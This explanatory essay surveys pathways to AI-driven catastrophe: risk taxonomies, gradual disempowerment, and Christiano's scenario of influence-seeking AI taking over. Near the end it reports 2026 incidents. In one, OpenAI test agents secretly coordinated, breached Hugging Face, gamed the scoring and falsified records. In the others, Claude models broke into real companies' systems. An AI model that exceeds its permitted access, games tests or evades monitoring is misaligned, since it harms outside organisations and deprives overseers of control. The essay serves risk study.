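A flowchart shows the steps in each pathway. In the biological pathway, a developer releases a tool for designing organisms, and a malicious user designs, produces and releases a pathogen. The developer could limit the tool, or governments could prepare for pandemics. For gradual loss of control, the hazard is hard to limit because people want capable AI, so most measures have to come later, such as meeting the needs of people who lose their jobs. Chin concluded that measures at the start of a pathway are necessary but not enough, because many of these risks are outside developers' control.

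Chin acknowledges that the flowcharts are single examples without probabilities. The flowchart for sudden loss of control comes from a work of fiction, and Chin observes that people worried about this risk usually focus on preventing or aligning superintelligence rather than working out concrete steps. The historical comparisons support only some of the links. Share prices recovered within half an hour in the Flash Crash, and the Chilean dictatorship ended after 17 years, so neither case helps explain why a loss of control would be permanent.

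### What an empty combination can show

Six of Chin's dimensions have two possible values and one has three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 combinations. If "variable" covers every value, the six risks in the table occupy 31 of these combinations. Chin's text, unlike the table, gives the competency and order of gradual loss of control as variable, which raises the number to 40. At least 152 combinations are therefore empty. Chin suggests exploring the dimensions to identify more risks, but leaves this to future research.

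None of the six risks has incompetence as its defining feature, so incompetence is a reasonable place to begin. One empty combination is unintentional, incompetent, caused by humans and AI together, multi-agent, non-linear, external and first-order. A hypothetical example is a group of hospitals in rich countries that use AI to order medicines. One hospital's system misclassifies a late delivery as a surge in demand and orders extra. Other systems detect the order and do the same, and busy managers approve everything. Soon the manufacturers have no medicines left for countries that never used such software.

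The combination led to the story but is no evidence that it could happen. A researcher would have to find out how many hospitals let software place orders, whether manufacturers ration supplies in a shortage, and how quickly a person could step in. If manufacturers already limit each hospital to its usual amount, the pathway fails. Even if they don't, a shortage of medicines falls far short of an existential catastrophe.

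A combination may be empty because it is impossible or harmless, or because nobody has looked. It can be hard to tell which without trying to think of an example. Harm can be both intentional and due to incompetence, for instance, though this sounds contradictory. A saboteur could corrupt a medical AI's data so that it recommends the wrong doses.

Even when a combination is occupied, researchers may not have explored it well. Chin notes that nanoweapons and AI-enabled surveillance by an authoritarian state have similar dimensions to CBRN weapons but arise through very different pathways. A team that crossed off that combination after studying pathogens would miss both.

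### Estimating how many pathways are missing

One could try using capture-recapture on lists of pathways to estimate how many are missing. Ecologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Software inspectors have adapted the method to estimate how many bugs they have missed.

As an invented illustration, suppose two teams work separately. One lists 30 pathways and the other lists 24, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 30, or 40%. If it found 40% of all pathways, its 24 imply a total of 60. In general,

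estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ overlap = (30 × 24) ÷ 12 = 60.

Together the teams have listed 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different pathways, which leaves an estimated 18 that neither has found. With such small numbers, chance alone makes this estimate very uncertain. A standard 95% range for the total runs from about 42 to about 75, so the number missing could be anywhere from zero to about 33.

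The estimate assumes that finding a pathway on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other. Teams that read the same books and know the same people tend to think of the same pathways, which enlarges the overlap and lowers the estimate. If the teams had 20 pathways in common instead of 12, the estimated total would be only 36. They would have listed 34 between them and would conclude that just two were missing, when they had actually overlooked many of the same pathways.

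Even the original overlap of 12 could be misleading. Suppose people with this training can think of 60 pathways, and the first team finds half of them and the second finds 40%. The expected counts are then 30 for the first team, 24 for the second and 12 for the overlap. If there are another 100 pathways that neither team would think of, these counts stay the same, but the true total is 160 and the teams have missed 118 pathways instead of 18.

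The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on AI, they may have only three pathways in common, which implies a total of 240. The overlap also depends on which entries count as the same pathway. "A cloud outage stops hospitals" and "hospitals depend on one supplier" could be one pathway or two. For similar teams that agree on how to count, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum. It counts trivial and terrible pathways equally, so it can't measure how much risk is missing.

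### What the EU asks AI developers to look for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to do some of this searching. The code is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such providers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider that doesn't adhere to the code must show compliance by other means. Adhering to the code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

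A signatory to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must follow a set process to identify "systemic risks", which are, roughly, large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. It first lists possible risks using general research, relevant information from the EU's AI Office, and information about its own and similar models, including serious incidents and near misses. It then analyses the nature and sources of these risks and decides which ones its model poses. Whatever it decides, it must also assess four specified risks, which the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

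The signatory must develop scenarios for each identified risk and use them to model it. Chin quotes a draft from March 2025 that defined this modelling as specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. The signatory must therefore describe causal pathways, and a broad argument that AI might escape control would not be enough. But the code requires only an "appropriate" number of scenarios at an appropriate level of detail, so much depends on the company's judgment and on how strictly the AI Office checks it.

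Some of the code's other duties could uncover pathways that nobody expected. Model tests must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Signatories must also keep gathering information after release, and the code suggests methods such as anonymous reporting channels and regular conversations with affected people. For earlier research, it suggests methods including incident databases, expert panels and interviews with lay people. The code doesn't require two teams to work separately, which a capture-recapture estimate would need.

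CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code could meaningfully improve AI safety if companies adopt it widely. The code is less suited to pathways that don't start with a single model. It does ask signatories to consider surrounding software and how quickly people are adopting AI. But if thousands of hospitals cut their trained staff while using models from five companies, each company could reasonably conclude that its own model was not the problem.

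The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter saw a related gap at the AI Office. In a statement accompanying the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that the Office's staff constantly face urgent deadlines, so "it is nobody's job" to scan the frontier of AI and consider what it means for the Office. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### Pathways that are dangerous to publish

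Some pathways are missing from public lists because the people who found them decided not to publish. Publishing can create an information hazard, which is a risk that comes from spreading true information. For example, a detailed account of how a virus could evade every vaccine would help health officials prepare, but it could also help an attacker make such a virus.

Publishing a prosaic pathway can be risky even though it describes an accident that nobody wants, because an attacker could cause the same events deliberately. In the earlier fault tree, a long power cut both stopped the computing service and prevented its restart. Hospitals that learned of this could buy bigger fuel tanks, but a saboteur would also learn which power lines to cut.

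Withholding a pathway also has drawbacks. People who could repair the weakness may never hear of it, and outsiders can't correct an analysis they haven't seen, the way Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the collider argument. Outsiders also can't tell whether a subject is missing from the literature because nobody has studied it or because the results were withheld. Two public lists would both omit the withheld pathways, so a capture-recapture estimate based on them would be too low.

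One researcher may not be able to keep a dangerous pathway secret. If ten researchers discover it independently, and each has a 10% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Expert committees can also change their minds. In December 2011, an American advisory board recommended leaving experimental details out of two papers on how H5N1 bird flu could spread through the air between ferrets. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it recommended publishing them, and both appeared that year.

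There are several options between full publication and silence:

- Researchers can publish the remedy without the details of the attack. A report can recommend that hospitals store two weeks' fuel without naming the power line.
- They can first warn whoever is able to fix the problem and publish after a deadline, as computer security researchers often do. Under the EU code, an AI company can't delay independent evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days, unless there is an exceptional need, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk.
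- They can give the details to a regulator in confidence. Signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office unredacted access to their safety frameworks, and EU law protects the confidential parts. This works only if the regulator has the expertise and the power to act.
- They can submit the pathway to a vetted panel that includes people with no stake in the result. The panel could publish the general subject and a date for reconsidering its decision, so that outsiders at least know that a withheld pathway exists.

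A panel small enough to keep a secret may lack the specialist who would notice a missing link or a strong barrier. The group that studied mirror bacteria had 38 members and needed expertise from several fields to see the danger. One compromise is to show each specialist only the part they need. An immunologist can judge whether a mirror cell would evade the immune system without seeing instructions for building one. Someone still has to combine the answers, and that person may be the only one able to notice how the parts interact.

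## Slow and cumulative routes to an AI catastrophe

Expert panels and scenario lists work best for dangers that centre on a recognisable event, such as the release of a virus. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that some dangers from AI may lack one, because harm can build up through many uses and decisions without any single event revealing the whole process. For instance, if a thousand courts consult similar software before granting bail, a slight bias in its advice could affect a whole country without producing one scandalous case.

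### Decisive and accumulative pathways

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of causal pathway. In a decisive pathway, one abrupt, overwhelming event causes the catastrophe. Her main example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent AI from a 2003 paper by Nick Bostrom. Its only goal is to make paperclips, so it seizes resources, stops people from switching it off, and eventually turns them into paperclips. In an accumulative pathway, many smaller harms weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

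Harm also spreads differently on an accumulative pathway. A superintelligent system could reach nearly everything, and each resource it gained would help it gain the next. On the accumulative pathway, many ordinary AI systems each disturb a few parts of society, such as the job market or the press, and the disturbances make one another worse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

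Kasirzadeh wanted to connect AI's social harms with existential risk, which researchers usually study separately. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries about existential risk were different from those of Timnit Gebru, who studies AI's social harms, and that hers were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, someone who works on surveillance or faked videos may already be addressing the early steps toward an existential catastrophe.

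Small harms can add up. Suppose a country has 100 points of spare capacity for emergencies, made up of repair crews, savings and trusted officials. Five AI-related problems each use up 2 points a year, and the country restores 10, so its capacity stays at 100. A blackout that uses up 50 points would be bad but survivable. Then one of the five problems, faked videos of officials, leads people to ignore official instructions, and the country restores only 6 points a year. Its capacity falls by 4 points a year and reaches 40 after fifteen years. The country can no longer absorb the same blackout, even though each of the five problems still uses up only 2 points a year.

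Harm accumulates in this example only because it arrives faster than people repair it. Anyone who claims that a real society is on an accumulative pathway therefore needs evidence about both harm and repair.

### A blackout in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrated her hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The name comes from the initials of the harms that have built up by then:

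- **Manipulation:** AI systems produce so much personalised propaganda and faked material that rational public debate is nearly impossible.
- **Insecurity:** criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens, and people can't tell genuine documents from fakes.
- **Surveillance and erosion of Trust:** democracies watch their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves.
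- **Economic destabilisation:** automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.
- **Rights infringement:** AI systems single out some groups for suspicion, and nobody has to answer for it.

An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. Riots break out, and people who stopped trusting their governments years ago don't cooperate with efforts to restore order. Faulty AI systems make things worse in hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

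The earlier harms matter because they leave society unable to respond. A society with trusted officials and sound banks might have come through the same blackouts. But the scenario is a weak test of this idea, because a simultaneous attack on three continents would be a disaster for almost any society. Kasirzadeh argues more generally that a modest shock could be enough to cause a catastrophe once society is fragile, and an ordinary regional power cut would have illustrated this better. The scenario's figures are not forecasts.

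She doesn't claim that her two categories cover everything, and writes in her conclusion that "other potential causal pathways to AI x-risk may exist". One candidate is a pathway that ends in permanent powerlessness without any trigger or collapse.

### Why institutions serve people they need

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes such a pathway, in which no AI system has to plot against anyone and each may do exactly what its owner asks.

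"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the answer is deliberate action, such as voting, striking or refusing to buy from a company. The other part, which the paper suggests may matter more, is that these institutions can't work without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

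Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. American consumers account for about 70% of their country's spending, and pay for labour has made up about 60% of its national income for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives them a reason to build schools and extend rights. Even a dictator needs guards, who can refuse orders. Beliefs and customs depend on people to pass them on, so a belief that ruins its believers tends to disappear along with their communities.

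AI could weaken each kind of dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. If AI can do nearly all mental work more cheaply, people may have little other work to move to. Companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Skills could decline even before AI can do the work, because few students would train for years for a profession they expect to vanish. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so workers might conclude from the good years that nothing is wrong.

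A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or satisfied. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. AI systems would also increasingly write, choose and even consume the cultural material that shapes what people believe. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing became training data, and models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

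Kulveit and colleagues argue that a healthy institution may not correct a failing one, because influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public opinion. A remedy can also shift the problem from one institution to another. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but people depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If the government also bans manipulative AI content, it gains power over what people read.

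The pathway has two possible endings. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than ever, but have little say in what happens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, which have new tools and audiences for their art but little influence within modern states. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run industries outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities. Chin's flowchart for gradual loss of control, one of the six pathways described earlier, shows the second ending, in which people lose their jobs and then can't pay for what they need to survive.

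### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control, which he called going out "with a whimper", and a sudden breakdown that could follow it, which he called going out "with a bang".

Christiano's "whimper" scenario comes from AI's skill at pursuing whatever people can easily measure. It is easier to reduce reported crime than actual crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help her work out what she really wants. A police force with powerful AI might therefore reduce complaints by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to correct without more AI, which would also pursue something measurable. Christiano thought people might never all agree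 that things had gone wrong, partly because many of them really would be getting richer.

The bang requires the extra assumption that training sometimes produces AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would behave well as long as good behaviour earned them more influence. But once society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together, they would have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, much as Kasirzadeh's collapse begins with an attack on a weakened society. In Christiano's scenario, however, the survivors would also face capable systems that they could not get rid of.

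In the comments, Wei Dai listed further scenarios, including AI propaganda that drives everyone effectively insane, and worried that readers would remember one vivid story as the main danger. Christiano agreed that AI would bring many risks and said he was describing only what happens if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what their users want.

### What people have observed so far

Most links in gradual disempowerment have some present-day or historical counterpart. The counterparts are always milder than the links.

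| Link | Observed | Conjectured |
|---|---|---|
| Governments serve people they depend on | Some governments that live on oil revenue answer less to their citizens | Governments that live on AI revenue would do the same |
| AI replaces human work | AI does some tasks and helps with many others | Nearly all work goes to AI, and pay for labour falls towards zero |
| AI shapes culture | Some people treat chatbots as close friends | Machines make most culture, partly for each other |
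| Governments gain means of control | Greek and Polish authorities have used spyware against opponents or activists | AI lets a government stop any uprising before it starts |
| One institution weakens another | Companies lobby against rules that would protect the public | AI drives this in the economy, politics and culture at once |
| The loss is permanent | Nothing comparable | People never regain control |

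The comparison with oil is useful but imperfect. Norway grew rich from oil and remained a democracy, perhaps because it was already one when it found the oil. Oil states also need people to staff their armies and ministries, so they can't show what a government would do if it needed nobody. Pensioners don't fit the theory neatly either, since they do little paid work but many democracies treat them well. Their votes protect them, though they live among workers whom the state still needs and who expect to retire.

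*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use language models now. Following a chatbot's advice counts only if the user ends up with, for example, a distorted view of reality or a value judgment that isn't really their own. The paper suggests that such cases could grow into the larger problem if teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but produce work that reflects human values less well. More and more important work would then drift away from those values. But the paper also describes Kulveit and colleagues' scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it studies. For example, a person who lets a chatbot write a message to their sister has lost something, but can still write the next one unaided.

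### The step from serious harm to permanent loss

The last row of the table is the hardest to fill. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in irreversible collapse, while the scenario from Kulveit and colleagues ends in permanent disempowerment, so the two need different explanations of why people never recover.

Kasirzadeh considered the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replied that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier one, and gave COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that quickly became global. This explains how a collapse could reach everywhere, leaving no undamaged country to help the others, but not why it would last. Trade and travel, for example, resumed after COVID-19.

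Kulveit and colleagues have a better explanation, because in their account people lose the means to regain control. A strike achieves nothing when nobody needs the strikers, and a revolt is unlikely to succeed against machines that can predict it. A country that put people back in charge would also become poorer and weaker than its rivals.

This explanation also requires that AI systems keep running without people, which was one of Vermeer's conditions for extinction, and that no group of people remains in command of them. If a few owners stayed in command, most people would be powerless, but that could change if the owners' heirs quarrelled or decided to share power. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that ownership is poor protection in times of rapid growth, as when the English landed aristocracy lost power to industrialists. The industrialists were people, however, so the example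 doesn't show that humanity as a whole can lose power.

Christiano went further in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. He imagined that people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers could stop anyone who tried to dismiss them. That would make the loss much harder to reverse, but only if the AI workers had goals they would defend against people. Arguments for a sudden takeover depend on the same assumption, and gradual disempowerment was attractive partly because it seemed not to require it.

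A slow loss of control could be a permanent, existential catastrophe or a long, terrible period of history, depending on whether recovery gets harder with time. Suppose people who have lost control have a 5% chance of regaining it in the first generation. If the chance stays at 5% in every later generation, the probability that they fail for 50 generations in a row is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If it instead halves with every generation, because skills and memories fade, the probability that they never regain control is about 90%. Neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues estimate how the chance of recovery changes over time.

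### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that society is too passive in the accounts of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that both include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would hold it back, such as social movements, strikes and votes for restrictions. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Predictions of an AI catastrophe could also prevent it by frightening people into action. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the turning point at which the expectation of very powerful AI changes AI's actual course.

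Jedlička's criticism is slightly unfair on some details. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries and describes citizens who resist surveillance, though the government responds by watching them more closely. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest and explain why it might stop working. The historical evidence is also mixed. Jedlička notes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Violent resistance to AI could also contribute to the damage Kasirzadeh fears, since riots and distrust are part of the causal chain in her scenario. Jedlička also warns against survivorship bias. Societies have often escaped technological traps, but people can study that record only because the escapes succeeded, and none of those societies faced machines more intelligent than its members.

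His point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Kulveit and colleagues expect a global and permanent loss, but the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently and may adopt it in daily life at different speeds. In the comments on Christiano's post, Carl Shulman imagined a world in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's machines remained under human control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back will fall behind. Even if they do, recovery could begin in a poor country that people still govern, so the loss would be permanent only if the other powers absorbed that country or kept it helpless.

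### Whether slow change leaves time

A slow process can be less dangerous than a sudden one because it gives people longer to respond, but only if they notice it while they can still reverse it. Suppose people could reverse the change until year 15, notice it in year 10, and need eight years to agree on a remedy. They would be three years too late. If everything happened at half the speed, they would notice in year 20 and have until year 30, so an eight-year response would succeed. But if they had noticed only in year 16 at the original speed, slowing the process by half wouldn't help, because they would notice in year 32, two years after the new deadline.

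People would probably notice their loss of influence late, partly because economic growth and rising incomes could hide it. Christiano added that if people fix small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to do more. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that human control in armed forces could shrink so subtly that nobody notices before people have given up their authority. An officer who approves 99 of 100 recommendations from a targeting system still appears to be in charge, but only the hundredth case, or a test, would show whether she could reject one.

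The slow phase may not last long. Christiano wrote in the comments that it could look brief to an onlooker, with perhaps about a year between a serious loss of control and a takeover by force. Shulman thought the in-between stage was unstable, because if people still had AI systems that mostly did what they wanted, they would use them to undo the damage, and if they had lost that ability, they would soon lose nearly everything else. If he is right, decisive and accumulative pathways are less distinct than their names suggest, because a slow one could end in a fast one, and people would need to act before the fast part began.

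### Whether anyone can test the idea

The category of slow AI risks has become very broad. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) places five kinds under accumulative risk: erosion of shared knowledge, concentration of power, mass unemployment, lock-in of present values, and enfeeblement, or growing helplessness without AI. Almost any bad news about AI could count as support for one of them, while a proponent could dismiss any improvement as temporary. Even careful writers combine different pathways. Chin defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event that triggers the catastrophe. But Chin's flowchart is based on gradual disempowerment, in which no such event occurs.

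Kasirzadeh anticipated the objection that her model was too complex to be useful. She replied that the complexity was an advantage because it reflects how societies work, and that researchers should respond with monitoring and computer simulations. Realism is a good reason to study interactions, but a model that fits every outcome cannot predict which one will occur. She leaves the choice of danger thresholds to later work. Two years later, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* still found that gradual disempowerment needed a formal framework to define it clearly, even for military systems alone.

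Individual links in the causal chain are easier to test than the whole chain. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, the share of major company decisions that AI systems make, how much popular culture comes from AI, and how hard laws are for people to understand. A researcher could test one of their claims by predicting that governments will respond less to public opinion as their revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 40% in ten countries and their governments remained as responsive as before, that would count against the claim.

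Most of these figures would measure how much work AI does, not whether people could take it back. Kulveit and colleagues list how to distinguish helpful assistance from a real loss of influence as an open question. A tax office could investigate this by running one department without AI for a week each year and recording how long the staff take to restore normal service. If that time grew from two days to two months over a decade, recovery would be getting harder, at least in that office, but people could still do something about it.

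## Which kinds of pathway remain least explored

The tax office's yearly week without AI would test only the recovery, which is one link in a pathway. It would not show what might make the AI fail or how far the trouble would spread. Research on catastrophes is often just as uneven. Experts may have studied the start of a pathway for decades without asking what would happen next, so calling a whole pathway explored or unexplored is misleading.

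### A test for each link

Each link needs its own evidence, as Sienicki and Sienicki argued, and three questions help to show how far research on it has got:

- Has anyone described the link precisely enough that the description could turn out to be wrong?
- Has anyone estimated how large or likely the effect is, and under what conditions?
- Has anyone compared the estimate with records, an experiment or a drill?

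A link is unexplored if nobody has studied it beyond the first question. By this test, the effect of smoke from a nuclear war was unexplored in the 1960s, although a few studies had mentioned it. The link also has to be consequential, meaning that understanding it better could change the estimated risk or the choice of remedy.

Suppose researchers put the chance of some accident this century at between 8% and 12%, and the chance that it would grow into a global disaster at between 1% and 50%. The chance of the disaster is then between 0.08% and 6%. If they learned that the accident's probability was exactly 10%, the range would still run from 0.1% to 5%. If they instead narrowed the chance that the accident would grow into a disaster to between 5% and 10%, the range would shrink to between 0.4% and 1.2%. Another study of the accident's probability, the more familiar link, would probably be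 easier to do but much less useful.

### What publication counts can show

In August 2024, researchers at MIT and elsewhere released the AI Risk Repository, a database meant to show which AI risks people write about. Its first version collected 777 risks from 43 existing lists and sorted them into 23 subdomains. The average list covered about a third of the subdomains. About 65% of the risks arose after the release of an AI system and only 10% before. The database had no subdomain for risks from many AI systems interacting until the maintainers added one in 2025.

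These counts suggest where to look, but a low count doesn't prove neglect, because the database counts entries in lists of risks, not the research behind them. It also doesn't count causal links. An entry about AI attacks on power grids counts once, whether its source covers only the first blackout or all the damage that follows, up to a failed recovery.

A subject may also have few publications because specialists use another name for it, because the results are secret, or because the question has been settled, as with the fear that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere. A high count can also mislead, since a hundred papers on AI-assisted hacking might all cover how the hacker gets in but not what happens afterward.

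A more useful count would record which links each paper in a sample estimates or tests. Researchers could then ask grid operators, hospital managers and emergency planners whether they have unpublished work on the links that appear unstudied. The five kinds of pathway below are candidates for such a check. They overlap, and no published count shows that they are the five least explored.

### Ordinary operating failures

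In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. An agent is an AI model that carries out long tasks on its own using software tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, and had left some safeguards off to see their full ability. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

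Instead, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained limited private data, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

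Several of the causes were mundane. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models before the incident, and some tasks were impossible because of mistakes that the test's developers hadn't noticed. Those 198 tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat. They expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained their answers, so some kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had the right answers. OpenAI's version of the program didn't check this, and the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

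OpenAI describes looking up solutions online as a primary motive, while METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. This matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not stop agents that already have them.

METR's investigation was independent but limited. Two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted.

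People had several chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the test, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, while the leaders in charge of the response still didn't understand why the messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised this as a failure to notice some warnings and to act on others. OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

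After OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during six of those runs. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the tests.

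In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, one belonging to a security company. The third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

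The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is not the chance that a model attacks when it can. Anthropic had selected runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, but most models may never have found a real target. The first search also missed a group of transcripts, where Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, dating from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

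Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. Its later assessment found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet and pursued their task recklessly. In a simulated version of the harmful-software case, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

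Both explanations can be right. A fault tree would join the open connection and the model's conduct with an AND gate, since removing either would have prevented these incidents. But a connection can also be opened on purpose. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online in a test where the UK's AI Security Institute had allowed internet access. The institute found no resulting harm outside the test.

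### Whether anyone had expected these failures

Earlier threat models, the descriptions of danger that people use to design safeguards, already included most of the separate parts. Sienicki and Sienicki cite a 2016 paper on AI systems that cause harm because developers specified their goals badly, and a 2023 overview that covered careless organisations and interactions between AI systems. OpenAI had studied for a decade how AI systems earn rewards in unintended ways, and had designed its test environment partly to prevent unauthorised internet use.

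OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have missed particular combinations of conditions. OpenAI wrote that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. Afterwards it advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated cyberattack needs continuous human direction, proceeds one step at a time, or is limited by human attackers' attention. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not anticipate the incidents in its pre-release testing. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Others may have described these combinations earlier, so the incidents are better evidence of gaps in these two companies' planning than in everyone's.

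These incidents do not demonstrate the later steps in a pathway to existential catastrophe. No hospital or power grid failed, and the victims are still operating. People stopped the tests once they understood what was happening. Anthropic found no sign in its cases that the models coordinated with each other, hid their actions or had any goal beyond the exercise. OpenAI's agents did coordinate, and some learned to falsify parts of their records, but they were still trying to pass a test.

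The incidents do provide evidence about an early part of the fourth link, failed intervention, because they show how slowly people can notice a problem. OpenAI began investigating eight days after the attack on Hugging Face started, and by then Hugging Face had discovered the intrusion on its own. Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases and about seven months to find the fourth. A pathway to catastrophe would need a similar delay in a system where a few hours without service would kill people, followed by damage that people could not contain or repair.

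Further investigations will probably reveal more about how the pathway starts than about that later damage. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to examine which safeguards were active in such incidents, whether particular training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR agreed with Anthropic to investigate the company's four cases for an initial eight weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a separate METR report of 5 November covers Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, so safety test results from one generation of models may soon be out of date.

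To study the missing links, a hospital group or a grid operator could run a drill based on the July events. The organisers would assume that agents had reached a scheduling system and nobody had noticed for eight days. Staff would work out what would stop, what they could still do by hand and how long repairs would take.

### Shared dependence on a few systems

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers on 19 July 2024, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most of the machines were working again within a week. The outage is good evidence that one ordinary mistake can disrupt many essential services at once. It is also some evidence that these services can recover, at least when the cause is easy to identify and the repair is simple.

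Essential institutions may also come to share AI models, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and this dependence could be harder to see. If 100 hospitals bought scheduling software from five companies, with 20 hospitals using each, a survey of suppliers would suggest that one failure could affect at most 20 hospitals. But if four of the companies built their software on the same AI model, one fault in the model could affect 80 hospitals.

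The failure might also be harder to notice than a computer crash, which users notice at once. If a model starts to underestimate how many nurses a ward needs, staff at each of the 80 hospitals might see only a slightly worse week and blame their own managers. The mistake would become obvious only if someone compared the hospitals, and that person might use the same model.

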